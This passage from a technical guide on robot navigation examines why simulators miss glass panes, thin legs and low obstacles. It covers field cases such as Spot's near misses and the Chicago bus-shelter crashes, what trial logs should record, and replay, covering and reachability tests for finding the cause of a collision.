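Only the real runs can reveal the glass pane, and only if a route leads the robot to it. Kadian and colleagues' circuit between cardboard boxes would not have led it there. The tests therefore have to include starts and goals between which the robot is likely to try to drive through the glass, with someone ready to stop it.

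Even then, SRCC can give no sign of the problem. Suppose one route in five leads through a glass door that is missing from the replica, and every policy hits it. In simulation, three policies succeed on 90%, 80% and 70% of routes, and each has the same success rate on the door routes as on the others. If the door is the only difference that affects success, they succeed on 72%, 64% and 56% of the real routes. Each real score is 0.8 times the simulated one, so the simulator still ranks the policies correctly and the SRCC is still 1.

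A pane missing from the replica can also lower the score of a robot that behaves well. Suppose the shortest path in the replica runs 4 metres through the door, but the shortest real route is 12 metres. A robot that takes the real route gets an SPL of 4/12, or 0.33, unless someone measures the shortest path in the real building.

Even with easier scanning, an engineer still has to check the replica for glass. *EmbodiedSplat* (Chhablani, 2025) trains navigation policies in scenes captured with a mobile device and rebuilt by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft blobs of colour. Software that works from images can also easily leave out a clean pane. Before the first run, the engineer has to add by hand any listed pane or mirror that the replica lacks, using tape-measured positions.

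Comparing the runs can also reveal a pane missing from the list. If the robot repeatedly stops or collides in one real doorway while its simulated counterpart passes through, the replica probably lacks something at that spot. A quick way to check is to replay the real robot's recorded movements in the replica, as *JoyAI-Sim* does for robot arms. If the simulated robot passes through a door that stopped the real one, the replica has no solid surface there, regardless of what its depth images show.

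## Recording collisions and near misses in real buildings and streets

A simulated replica that lacks a building's glass cannot reproduce a collision with it, so the evidence has to come from robots operating in real places. Useful records are scarce because most trials are designed to measure something else. Two of the clearest near misses occurred in a study of how well a robot finds everyday objects.

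### Two near misses in 66 searches

Chua and colleagues sent a Spot robot to look for 11 kinds of object, from fridges to whiteboard markers, on a university floor with offices, laboratories and kitchens. The robot searched for each object three times from each of two starting points. A search succeeded if the robot identified the right object and got within 1.4 metres of it. Spot succeeded in 30 of 66 searches, or 45.5%, compared with 53.9% for the same search method in simulation.

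Spot ended at the wrong object in 15 of the 36 failed trials and ran out of steps in 14. In five, it entered an area the researchers had placed off limits. In the other two, trials 41 and 52, an operator stopped Spot as it headed toward an office's glass wall.

The search method sends the robot to frontiers, the boundaries between floor mapped as free and floor not yet mapped. Both times, the depth camera missed the wall, and the planner drew a path through it to a frontier inside the office. Spot's own collision detection did not react, probably because it also relies on depth cameras.

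Chua and colleagues report that the camera "did not register" the wall, which could mean that it returned no distance or that it measured the distance to something behind the glass. The robot chose a frontier inside the office, which is possible only if the map already marked some floor behind the glass as free. That suggests the camera read through the glass, unless the mapping software also marks floor as free when it gets no reading. The raw depth images would show which happened.

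The near misses are good evidence of how a depth camera and a map perform around glass, but not of what a policy learns in a simulator without glass, because no part of this system learned to avoid obstacles in simulation.

Both near misses happened in searches from the same starting point, and some of the routes from there lead to offices. The 33 searches from the other starting point had no near misses, so if the researchers had used only that point, they would have reported no trouble with glass.

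### Why the success rate hides the danger

Without the two glass trials, the success rate is 30/64, or 46.9%. By that count, glass explains about 1.4 points of the 8.4-point gap between simulation and reality. Even if Spot had found its object in both trials, the rate would have been 32/66, or 48.5%, so glass accounts for at most 3 points. Chua and colleagues give an adjusted rate of 50.8%, but that also excludes the five off-limits trials and does not isolate the effect of glass.

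Much of the gap may come from the choice of objects. The simulated benchmark used six large and medium-sized objects, while the real trials added small ones, which Spot found in only 5 of 18 searches. It found the large and medium ones in 25 of 48 searches, or 52.1%, close to the simulated rate. The real camera also had a usable range of 3 metres instead of the simulated 5, and the building had long hallways that used up steps. Chance could also account for the whole gap, since the 95% confidence interval for 30 successes in 66 searches is about 34% to 57%.

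A success rate counts nearly walking into a glass wall and failing to find a whiteboard marker as the same failure. Suppose a new version of the system succeeded in 36 of the 66 searches but headed for glass in six. Its success rate would rise from 45.5% to 54.5%, even though it headed for glass three times as often as before.

Excluding safety stops makes this worse. If 20 of the 36 failures had been stops at glass, excluding them would have raised the score to 30/46, or 65%. This adjusted rate rises when the operator has to step in more often, so the stops need a separate count.

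Two near misses in 66 trials is a rate of 3%. The usual exact method gives a 95% interval from 0.4% to 10.5%, but it assumes that the trials are independent and have the same risk, and here the starting point evidently mattered. Both near misses occurred in the 33 trials that began at one of the starting points, a rate of 6% with an interval from 0.7% to 20%. Neither rate applies to another building, or even to another starting point on the same floor.

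The rate should also be calculated per encounter rather than per trial, because a robot can head for a glass wall only when it comes near one. If Spot came within view of the office four times and headed for it twice, the rate was 50%. If it came within view 50 times, the rate was 4%. The paper doesn't report how many encounters there were.

Small trials can easily miss the problem. OpenFrontier, another search method that researchers have run on Spot, had ten real trials. At a near-miss rate of 2 in 66, ten trials would include no near misses about 74% of the time. Chua and colleagues also note that several earlier teams reported successful deployments without analysing their failures, so the lack of reported near misses in that work is weak evidence that none occurred.

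### Thin, overhanging and low obstacles

Other real obstacles can also be missing from the policy's input. In *GLST*, Liang, Ardalan and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation policy in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot-training software, and ran it on Spot. The policy succeeded in 31 of 36 real trials (86.1%). Its view of the surroundings is a height map, which stores a single height for each patch of ground.

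If the map stores only the height of a tabletop, the space underneath looks solid, and the robot avoids a gap it could walk through. Liang, Ardalan and colleagues report such false obstacles under overhangs. They also report that the map may leave out thin objects such as chair and table legs.

Both the camera and the map can miss a thin leg. With the stereo camera from the earlier examples, a leg 3 cm wide covers about 6 pixels at 2 metres and 3 pixels at 4 metres. Matching software usually compares patches several pixels wide, so at a distance a patch on the leg contains mostly background. Even if the leg appears in the map, the policy may receive only a sample of the map's points. With one sample every 10 cm, a leg 3 cm square contains a sample point only 9% of the time, although the robot gets more chances to detect it as it moves.

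The software on the real robot also fills invalid points in the height map with the nearest valid value. If the cameras return nothing at a pane of glass, this step could fill the gap with the height of the nearby floor. The policy receives a mask marking which parts of the map are visible, so its input may still show that the height there was not measured.

Liang, Ardalan and colleagues describe these as general weaknesses of the height map and do not tie them to particular collisions. They also report a fault in the simulated physics. Every obstacle stayed in place during training, so the policy never learned what happens when it pushes a chair.

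*Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation* (Finke, Martis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of low obstacles by comparing two policies on a small wheeled robot. One used a LiDAR on top of the robot that scans a single horizontal plane. The other used four colour cameras and a neural network that estimates depth from their images. With each policy, the robot drove to three endpoints in an arena 8 metres square, ten times each. A motion-capture system gave both policies the goal's exact position, so any difference came from how they sensed obstacles.

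The LiDAR policy succeeded in 37% of its runs and the camera policy in 80%. Most of the LiDAR policy's failures were collisions with obstacles too low for the scan to detect. The 30 runs are not independent tests because they covered only three routes, but the camera policy did better on all three.

The simulator could have predicted this. During training, the LiDAR policy received a special scan that registered obstacles wherever the robot's body would not fit, including ones above or below the real scanner's plane. Finke and colleagues then tested the policy in simulation with that scan and with a realistic one:

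| Obstacles in the arena | LiDAR policy, training scan | LiDAR policy, realistic scan | Camera policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | 89% | 96.5% |
| 15 | 93% | 73.5% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 95% | 58% | 92% |
| 25 | 89.5% | 50% | 82% |

The training scan is wrong in the same way as one that registers a glass pane as a wall, but simulating low obstacles correctly doesn't require a special model of light. The developer only has to put the simulated scanner at the real scanner's height and cast the rays at the objects' true shapes.

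The comparison is a little unfair to LiDAR. Finke and colleagues chose the special scan because the LiDAR policy was mainly meant to supply examples for the camera policy to imitate. A LiDAR policy trained with the realistic scan might have learned to move more cautiously, as the ANYmal policy did when half of its obstacles were hidden.

The camera policy's advantage may not carry over to glass either. The researchers fine-tuned its depth network on 24,499 pairs of colour and depth images from warehouses, using depth from a time-of-flight camera. If that camera measured the distance to objects behind a window instead of to the glass, the network learned to give the wrong distance too.

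These obstacles also differ in whether another look helps, which affects what a trial has to cover:

| Obstacle | Typical error | Does another approach help? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean glass | Left off the map | Sometimes, if the sensor faces the pane squarely |
| Thin leg | Left off the map | Usually, because the leg fills more of the image at close range |
| Overhang on a height map | Space underneath marked as blocked | Rarely, because the map still stores one height |
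| Object below a LiDAR's scan plane | Left off the map | No, at any angle or distance on level ground |

### Two broken bus shelters in Chicago

In March 2026, two food-delivery robots from different companies smashed the glass of bus shelters in Chicago within a few days of each other. Nobody was hurt. The causes have not been established, though both crashes look like typical cases of a robot failing to detect glass. Almost all the explanations come from the two companies.

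Sources give different dates for the first crash. A Serve Robotics robot crashed through a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighbourhood on Sunday 22 March, according to *Incident 1567* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems. Popular Science gives Monday 23 March. Sunday is better supported because The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* attributes that date to the head of a construction company next to the shelter, who supplied the security footage.

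He placed the crash in the morning. A later news article, reposted by the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, as *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), puts it at about 4 p.m. The time matters because glass looks different in different light. Accounts of the robot's path also differ. Popular Science describes a robot that was almost halfway past the shelter when it suddenly veered into it, while The Spokesman-Review describes it rolling directly into the side panel. A robot's sensors get a very different view of a pane when it travels alongside and then turns than when it approaches head-on.

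Serve at first gave no cause for the crash. By mid-April, the company attributed it to three sensor systems that all failed to detect the glass at the same time, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026). Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, called this unusual because when one sensor fails, the others usually catch the failure.

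That reasoning holds only if the sensors fail for unrelated reasons. If each sensor independently misses 5% of panes, all three miss the same pane about once in 8,000. But if all three depend on light and a clean pane lets light through, they could all miss the same 5% of panes, or one in 20. This could happen without any of the sensors breaking down. Serve has not said what each sensor measured.

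The second crash, at about 8:30 a.m. on Tuesday 24 March, involved a robot from Coco Robotics. Popular Science notes that Coco had recently announced a new system for locating its robots from camera images, which led to speculation online, but the company ruled out a location error. In the article reposted by GRASP Lab, Coco's Carl Hansen blames muted light, which made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator's decision to drive around one of the shelter's posts and through the shelter. He says the crash "was not a sensor malfunction".

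If Coco's account is right, a person chose the route. That would contradict the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an AI-generated database entry that blames navigation system failures for the Chicago crashes and a similar one in Valence. The entry cites no technical findings, so it adds little to the company's account. But Coco's account is also incomplete, because clouds don't explain why the robot's laser sensors, which supply their own light, failed to stop it.

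Vijay Kumar, the University of Pennsylvania's dean of engineering, told the same article's reporter that rain may have washed winter dirt off the shelters, which would make the glass harder for cameras and lasers to detect. He presented this as a guess and had not examined the robots.

Serve and Coco both use simulation, but that alone does not show that the crashes were sim-to-real failures. NVIDIA reports that Serve trains its models on real data and synthetic data from Isaac Sim, and that its robots collect a million miles of real data a month. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* adds that Serve tests its robots in thousands of simulated scenarios. NVIDIA's *How Urban Simulation is Building Better Autonomous Delivery* mentions that Coco uses Isaac Sim to validate its robots. None of these accounts establishes whether the simulated streets contained glass shelters, how the simulated sensors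 responded to them, or whether the part that failed was trained on any simulated data.

The companies' safety records aren't enough to determine how common such crashes are. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports Coco's statement that this was its first collision with a structure like this in more than a million miles. One crash in a million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 40 million miles to one in 180,000. For most of those miles, the robots presumably had no pane in their path, so the total is little help in estimating the risk at each shelter. CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* mentions another robot that drove along the same stretch of road without trouble. That is also weak evidence, because a robot can pass a shelter safely without detecting its glass if its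 route doesn't lead into the pane.

### What a trial log must contain

Each of these cases leaves a question that a better record would answer. The log has to preserve what happened at every stage between the glass and the wheels or legs:

| Record | Question it answers | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Raw depth images, laser returns and colour images, before any filter | Did each sensor detect the pane, return nothing or read through it? | Serve's three sensors |
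| The input that the policy or mapping software actually received | Did software remove a correct reading or fill a gap? | The height map in *GLST* |
| The map, the chosen goal and the planned path | Was the pane on the map, and did the path cross it? | Spot's route into the office |
| Commands from the policy, planner, safety software and operator, with the robot's actual motion | Who or what steered towards the glass? | Coco's remote operator |
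| Measured position and condition of the glass | How far away was it, at what angle, and was it clean, wet or dirty? | The washed bus shelters |
| Every intervention and contact, with the time, speed, distance and reason | Was it a collision, a near miss or a needless stop? | The operator's stops in trials 41 and 52 |

The glass positions in the log have to come from a tape measure or a survey, because the robot's own map omits any pane its sensors missed. The survey from the simulator audit can supply the positions, but someone has to note whether each door was open or closed during the trial.

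Commands from each part of the system need a separate log entry. Liang, Ardalan and colleagues admit that some of their failures are hard to attribute, because a trained policy chose the speed and direction while a separate controller moved the legs. They also turned on Spot's own obstacle avoidance for some experiments and turned it off for others. Without a record of that setting, nobody can tell whether the policy or Spot's software avoided an obstacle.

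All the entries need a common clock. At 2.2 metres per second, roughly the top speed of Coco's robots, a robot travels 1.1 metres in half a second. A half-second timing error is enough to make a brake command sent before contact appear to come after it.

A simpler log can be enough for training. In 2017, Gandhi and colleagues deliberately crashed a drone and trained it on the camera images and crash signals. But those records can't show whether a depth sensor, a map or a planner was at fault, so they aren't enough for the tests of cause.

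A depth camera that records 30 uncompressed images a second, each 848 by 480 pixels with two bytes per pixel, produces about 88 GB an hour. Instead of saving everything, a robot can keep the latest 30 seconds in memory (about 0.7 GB) and save them whenever an operator intervenes, the safety software brakes or the accelerometer registers a jolt.

Such triggers don't record near misses that nobody noticed. In one of Spot's searches for a whiteboard marker, the robot kept switching between distant goals, so its planner could produce a path through glass and replace it before an operator reacted. If the log keeps every planned path, a short program can check afterwards which ones crossed a surveyed pane of glass. An end-to-end policy may have no planned path, in which case the program can project the commanded speed and direction forward instead.

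The program also needs a rule for when a crossing counts as a near miss. One option is to count it when the robot is too close for a person to be sure of stopping it. At 2.2 metres per second, a robot travels 2.2 metres during a one-second reaction and another 2.4 metres if it then brakes at 1 m/s². A crossing would therefore count if the robot were still following the path through the glass when it was 4.6 metres away. For a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, the limit would be about 0.6 metres.

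The log should also include uneventful approaches, because calculating a collision or near-miss rate requires the total number of approaches. Each entry can be short, listing the pane, the angle, the closest distance, and the shares of readings that fell at the pane, fell beyond it or were missing. If 100 independent approaches to similar panes produce no near miss, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per approach.

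## Finding which gap in the simulator caused a failure

A good log shows what a robot sensed and did before it hit a pane of glass, but different faults can lead to the same collision. Chua and colleagues list undetected glass walls as only one of several "plausible contributors" to the lower success rate in their trials with the Spot robot. To establish a cause, an engineer has to change one thing at a time and check whether the robot still heads for the glass.

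Many simulator errors do no harm, so finding one doesn't show that it caused the failure. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy can work well on a real robot despite mismatches between simulation and reality if it is robust to them. The engineer can start with two tests that need only the log, then repeat the trial with the glass covered, and finally try to reproduce the collision in simulation.

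### Comparing the reading with the true distance

The engineer picks a moment when the robot could still have stopped and uses the surveyed position of the pane to work out what each sensor should have measured. A LiDAR beam at an angle θ from the perpendicular should measure D/cos θ, where D is the perpendicular distance to the pane, so a pane 1.5 metres away should read 1.73 metres at 30 degrees. If the robot's estimated position is off by a few centimetres, the engineer can still tell a reading from the pane apart from one from a wall 4 metres away, but may not be able to if a blind hangs 5 cm behind the glass.

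The engineer then follows the data from the sensor to the wheels until something is wrong:

- If the raw reading misses the pane, the sensor is the first suspect.
- If the raw reading is right but the policy or mapping software received something else, a filter or the handling of missing readings changed it.
- If the mapping software received the right distance but left the pane off the map, the fault is in the mapping.
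- If the pane is on the map and the planned path crosses it, the fault is in the planner. For an end-to-end policy, the equivalent is a command to drive on despite a correct input.
- If the robot received a timely command to stop and still hit the glass, the likely causes are a delay, weak brakes or a wrong estimate of its stopping distance.

*SC3-Eval* (2026), which generates video to predict how robot arms will perform, similarly labels each failed run with the first success criterion it violates.

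The first error does not always cause the collision. A depth camera may have missed the pane, but a policy that was never penalized for collisions in training might have driven the robot into it even if the camera had detected it. *Physical AI* (2026), a book on robots and other physical systems, makes this point about models that predict a robot's surroundings. An error can suggest which component failed, but the diagnosis remains a hypothesis to test because errors can spread between components.

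### Replaying the log with the pane inserted

To test whether the missing reading mattered, the engineer adds the pane to the recorded depth images and runs the robot's software on them again. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) gives a rule for adding virtual objects to real depth images: at each pixel, keep the nearer of the two distances. A person standing in front of the glass then stays in front of it. Missing readings need an exception, because if the software stores them as 0, the rule keeps the 0 instead of the distance to the pane.

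If the camera faces the pane squarely, every pixel on the pane gets the same depth. For a pane at an angle, the depth at pixel (u, v) is

Z = d / (n · r), with r = ((u − cₓ)/f, (v − c_y)/f, 1)

where d is the perpendicular distance from the camera to the plane of the glass, n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the glass, (cₓ, c_y) is the image centre and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose the pane is 1.5 metres straight ahead and turned by 30 degrees, which makes d 1.30 metres. With a focal length of 420 pixels, the depth is 1.16 metres at a point 210 pixels to one side of the centre and 2.11 metres at the same distance on the other side.

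The engineer first replays the log unchanged. If the software doesn't produce the commands in the log, the recording lacks something the robot used, such as its goal or the contents of the policy's memory, and the test can't continue. If the commands match, the engineer replays the log with the pane inserted into every frame, because any frames without it could clear it from the map.

If adding the pane's missing depth readings makes the software brake or turn early enough, their absence explains the collision, and the policy can handle a pane that it detects. If the commands don't change, a better depth sensor alone would not have prevented the collision. In a modular system, the engineer can then insert the pane directly into the map. If the path changes only after this second step, the mapping software discarded the pane.

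The replay is reliable only up to the first command that differs from the original run. After that, the robot would have been somewhere else, so the recorded images would no longer match its position. The test can show that the robot would have started to brake, but not that it would have found another route.

*Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* compares maps built from raw and corrected depth, using iPhone 17 Pro recordings of places with several glass doors. In one of these scenes, the planner drew a path through the doors on the raw-depth map and a collision-free route on the corrected map. Only the depth data differed, so the glass missing from the raw-depth map explains the dangerous path. The test involved a planner and no moving robot, so it does not show how a trained policy would respond.

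Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a small car on a real track. On a course with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, their modular driving system failed in 4 of 8 real runs but in none of 8 simulated ones. When they bypassed the car's perception and gave the planner the true obstacle positions from a motion-capture system, the real car completed all 8 runs. They conclude that perception caused the failures. This is probably right, but with so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise about 8% of the time even if the bypass had no effect.

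The same study shows that the first mismatch an engineer finds may not have caused the failure. When the simulated car received the throttle commands recorded on the real one, it travelled 30% farther. Its left turns had a radius of about 1 metre instead of 1.8. Despite these large errors in the simulated physics, both cars completed the course once the planner had the true obstacle positions.

An end-to-end policy has no separate list of obstacles to replace, so the engineer has to insert the pane into its depth images. If the policy also uses a colour camera, the depth image then shows a surface where the colour image shows an open view. A policy that was not trained on this combination may respond unpredictably, and the result is then weak evidence of how it would behave with a better depth sensor.

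### Repeating the trial with the glass covered

The engineer tapes matte paper or opaque film over the glass and repeats the approach from the same starting points towards the same goal. The covered pane is still solid and in the same place, but the robot's optical sensors can now measure it. Bare and covered trials should be mixed in random order, because a change in sunlight could otherwise look like an effect of the cover. To avoid damaging the door, the engineer can count a contact whenever the robot crosses the line past which it could no longer stop in time.

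In an invented example, a robot makes contact in 8 of 10 trials with bare glass and in 0 of 10 with covered glass. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a split if the cover made no difference. In that case, the 8 contacts would be a random selection from the 20 trials. There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 trials from 20, and in 45 of them all 8 are trials with bare glass. In another 45, all 8 are trials with covered glass, which would be an equally extreme result in the other direction. The two-sided p-value is

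p = (45 + 45) / 125,970 ≈ 0.0007

so chance is a poor explanation. Smaller experiments can easily be inconclusive. Three contacts in five bare trials and none in five covered ones gives a p-value of 0.17.

The test assumes independent trials, so the engineer should vary the starting point and angle a little. Even then, the result applies only to this door and these approaches, and zero contacts in ten trials is compatible with a true contact rate of up to 31% for covered glass. The engineer should also check the logs from the two bare-glass trials without contact. If a smear or a perpendicular approach gave the robot some readings at 1.5 metres in those two trials but not in the other eight, the logs support the same explanation as the covered trials.

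But besides changing depth, the cover hides the scene behind the glass from the colour camera, removes reflections and may darken the room. A robot that finds its position from surfaces behind the glass can no longer see them. The cover can also remove the robot's reason to approach the glass. If the office's glass wall had been covered, for example, the unexplored space behind it would not have appeared on Spot's map, and Spot might have gone elsewhere without having to avoid the pane. Giving the robot a fixed goal on the far side of the glass prevents this, provided the robot can reach it by another route.

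To separate depth from colour, the engineer can alter the depth images while the robot drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues merged real and simulated images live on their car, so this is feasible at least on small vehicles. It allows four kinds of trial:

| | Colour camera sees bare glass | Colour camera sees the cover |
|---|---|---|
| **Depth image shows the wall behind** | Bare glass | Covered glass, with software replacing the pane's depth by the wall's |
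| **Depth image shows the pane** | Bare glass, with software inserting the pane | Covered glass |

If the robot makes contact whenever the depth image shows the wall, regardless of the colour image, the depth reading is responsible. If it makes contact whenever the colour image shows bare glass, it is relying on colour. If it makes contact only when the depth image shows the wall and the colour image shows bare glass, evidence of the pane in either image is enough to stop it.

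### Making the simulated pane solid but undetectable

In the last test, the engineer tries to reproduce the collision in the simulator. They give the pane a collision shape, remove the pane from the simulated depth image and start the robot from the logged position at the logged speed.

A collision in this test is weaker evidence than it seems. The policy receives the same depth readings as at an open doorway, so almost any policy that drives through doorways will hit the pane. The engineer learns more if the simulated robot doesn't hit the pane, because something absent from the simulation must have led the real robot into the glass. That could be an operator's command, an error in the robot's estimated position or a reflection.

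A simulated collision is more informative when the simulated pane closely matches the real one. The door frame should stay visible, and if the real pane returned 3% of the LiDAR beams at some angle, the simulated one should too. The engineer can then compare where the robot hits the pane, how fast it is moving and what it does next in the simulated and real collisions.

Next, the engineer makes the pane detectable and changes nothing else. If the collisions stop, the simulated sensor response caused them. If they continue, the policy handles even a detectable pane badly, and correcting the sensor model won't help unless training also changes.

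Comparing the real and simulated robots during and after contact tests the simulator's physics. If the real robot stops abruptly at the glass while the simulated one slides along it or passes through it, the contact model is wrong. That error can't explain why the robot's sensors missed the pane, but it may explain why the policy learned to treat contact as harmless. Replaying the logged commands in the simulator tests the braking. If the simulated robot stops 10 cm short of the pane while the real one hits it, the simulator underestimates the stopping distance.

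Each version of the test needs many runs. *RoboBugBench* (2026), which tests automatic repairs to navigation software in simulation, reports that repeated runs change the verdict about 40% of the time, even though they differ only in uncontrolled timing. A single collision or safe run in simulation could easily be due to timing alone.

### From symptom to test

An engineer with only a description of the failure can start from the symptom. The tests in the last column separate the likely causes:

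| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Drives at a pane at full speed | The sensor measures through the glass, or the software stores missing readings as maximum range. | Insert the pane into the logged depth images. If the robot brakes in the replay, the raw pixels show which of the two happened. |
| Freezes in front of a pane | The software stores missing readings as zero, or the map contains false obstacles around the glass. | Replay the log with true distances. If the robot sets off along a free route, false readings held it back. |
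| Tries to enter a reflected room | The sensor reports the distance to reflected objects. | Cover the mirror and keep the same goal. If the robot stops trying, alter depth and colour separately. |
| Gets stuck along a wall | The policy learned to slide along walls in simulation. | Check that the readings were correct, then repeat the run in simulation with sliding off. If the robot gets stuck there too, the contact model is the likely cause. |
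| Clips thin legs | The leg is missing from the scan or map, or the robot steers too imprecisely. | Insert the leg's true shape into the policy's input. If the commands don't change, check the steering and the robot's simulated width. |

Stopping at a glass wall is a fault only if the robot has a free route around it. Guo and colleagues show how false obstacles can block such a route. Some of the glass-mapping programs they tested marked free floor near the glass as blocked, and in the worst cases the local path became shorter or disappeared. They present these cases as illustrations and did not measure how often a robot would have stopped. The robot's own safety software can also hold it in place, so the engineer should check the command log before attributing the stop to the map.

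### Searching a simulator for collisions

All these tests start from a known failure. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) presents a program that searches for failures before they happen by computing which starting states lead a camera-driven robot into a collision.

In their indoor case, a wheeled robot drives through simulated copies of Stanford University buildings. A neural network receives a colour image, the robot's speeds and the goal, and picks a point to drive towards. A conventional planner turns this point into a smooth movement. The robot's state is its position, heading, speed and turning speed. The researchers covered part of the range of possible states with a grid of 51 × 51 × 21 × 21 × 21, or about 24 million, points. At each grid point, the simulator rendered the image and the program recorded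 how the robot would respond.

The program then works backwards from the obstacles. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest obstacle, with negative values inside one. The value V(x) is the smallest such distance that the robot will reach if it starts from x. In discrete time steps,

V(x) = min( l(x), V(x′) )

where x′ is the state one step later. If V(x) is zero or less, the robot will collide. For example, if a robot 10 cm from a glass door will drive into it, that state is unsafe. A state 20 cm away that leads to the state 10 cm away is then unsafe too. The unsafe region grows backwards until it reaches states in which the policy turns away in time.

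For the indoor case, the researchers also required the robot to reach its goal. States outside the resulting safe set can therefore include some where the robot doesn't collide with anything but fails to arrive, so someone has to run the simulation from a state to see what goes wrong.

This method renders each image once, instead of at every step of every run. The indoor search took about 6.5 days, six of them for rendering images and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would have taken 11,000 days. A random search is a fairer comparison. In their other case, an aircraft taxiing along a runway, it took an average of 145 random runs to find one rare failure. At six seconds per run, the random search took under 15 minutes, compared with 6.5 hours for the full computation, but it doesn't show the whole region from which the aircraft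 fails.

The indoor search led the researchers to several kinds of collision, and they tested the causes of some more thoroughly than others:

- The robot clipped a table corner and chair legs because it turned too little. It succeeded when it started farther from the chairs, which the researchers attribute to a less obstructed view. But the new start also gave the robot more room to turn, so the test changed two things at once.
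- The robot tried to pass through gaps too narrow for its body, which has a radius of 20 cm. The researchers suggest that depth data might help but did not test this.
- The robot drove into a particular wall. When they gave the wall the colour of another one, the network chose a sensible point on the floor. This change isolates the wall's appearance well.
- The robot drove into a glass door. The researchers' explanation is that the wooden part around the glass was low and the network could see the floor through the door. They report no test that changed the glass.

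The glass door is a useful case because no depth sensor was involved. The simulated door was solid, and the network had trained entirely in simulated buildings from the same collection. A policy can therefore fail to avoid glass even when the simulator makes it solid, although its training may have included few glass doors. To test whether transparency caused the failure, an engineer could make the glass opaque in the colour image and change nothing else, just as Chakraborty and Bansal changed only the colour of the wall.

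The chair legs also show why you can't identify a cause from its symptom alone. The robot running the LiDAR policy that Finke and colleagues tested hit obstacles too low for its scan, while this robot detected the chairs and started to turn. A better sensor position would help only the first robot.

The aircraft case provides the most convincing test of a cause. The aircraft left the runway because its network mistook a side marking for the centre line. Covering the marking with a patch of runway colour in the image fixed the problem. In night images, the error fell as the marking was made dimmer. A similar test for glass would vary the pane's opacity in steps and record the opacity at which the policy starts to avoid it.

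### Grouping recorded collisions

Chakraborty and Bansal examined the failures by hand, which is impractical for thousands of recordings. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, use language models instead. For each collision, their program takes the camera frames from around the impact and drops near-duplicates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can interpret images, describes the scene and suggests a cause. A second model, o4-mini, groups the explanations several times under differently worded instructions, then merges the results and assigns each collision to the merged groups.

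The researchers applied the method to collisions of a camera-driven robot in a simulated Stanford office. The groups included glass doors, thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged gaps. Several match causes that Chakraborty and Bansal had identified by hand, which shows that the method can recover known problems without labels. However, the studies are not independent, because they share an author and a collection of simulated buildings. Neither indoor case involved a physical robot, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real robots hit glass doors.

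The indoor recordings had no expert labels, so Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy on videos of robots that failed at kitchen tasks. A language model judged that the explanations agreed with the expert's for 76% of 100 simulated videos and 57% of 30 real ones. In the kitchen test, the model that wrote the explanations also received the robot's planned actions, whereas the indoor recordings consisted of front-camera images.

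Images alone can't distinguish most of the faults in the symptom table. One robot might hit a glass door because its depth camera missed the pane, another because its brakes responded late, and a third because an operator steered it there. All three videos would end with a glass door filling the view, and "the robot failed to detect the glass" would sound right for each. Gupta and colleagues warn that such models "may produce plausible but incorrect explanations". Depth images, maps and commands would give the model more evidence, but its answer would still need to be checked with one of the tests above.

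An engineer who groups only the collisions may mistake a common obstacle for a major cause. If glass doors appear in 30% of the collision recordings and in 30% of the safe recordings from the same building, they may have nothing to do with the collisions. The engineer therefore needs the same count for safe runs.

The groups can be useful even when the explanations are wrong. Gupta and colleagues used the groups to choose where to collect 40,000 more training samples. After further training, the robot's failure rate in the simulated trials fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the extra samples came from all over the building. Their examples of the chosen places are featureless walls and thin objects, so the improvement does not show that extra data helps with glass.

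### Causes outside the simulator

A search inside a simulator can find a failure only if the simulator represents its cause. If a glass door has no collision shape, l(x) never becomes zero at the pane, and the search counts every state that leads through the pane as safe. If the pane is solid but the simulated depth camera measures it perfectly, a depth-based policy stops in time and the search again finds no failure. Chakraborty and Bansal found the glass-door failure because the simulator made the door solid while the colour image showed the floor behind it.

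A faster search doesn't remove this limit. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) replaced the grid with a neural network to cover more conditions in the aircraft case. The search covered three times of day and two kinds of cloud cover, and took about 15 hours. It could not reveal a failure caused by a wet runway, because it didn't include rain.

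Comparing the simulator with real runs helps only partly. The algorithm in *What Went Wrong?* (2023) runs the same policy in both, varies the simulator's adjustable parameters and learns which ones affect the difference between the robot's simulated and real paths. If none of the parameters describes glass, the algorithm can't identify glass as the cause. If a real robot stops at a pane while the simulated one drives on, raising the simulated friction would shorten the simulated path and bring it closer to the real one, even though friction didn't stop the real robot.

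Simulation is more dependable for finding faults in the software itself. A planner that ignores blocked cells will do so with any map, but a simulated depth camera measures through glass only if someone has built that behaviour into the simulator. *RoboBugBench* cites earlier work that found even a crude simulator can reveal most real navigation bugs, though the benchmark's own verdicts have not been checked on real robots.

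An engineer who knows where the glass is can partly work around the limit by running the search twice. Every pane is solid in both searches but detectable only in the first. The second search needs new images only for states where a pane is in view. In states that are safe in the first search but unsafe in the second, the robot depends on a reading that its real sensor may not provide, so approaches from those states are the ones to test first on the real robot.

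## Correcting the simulator

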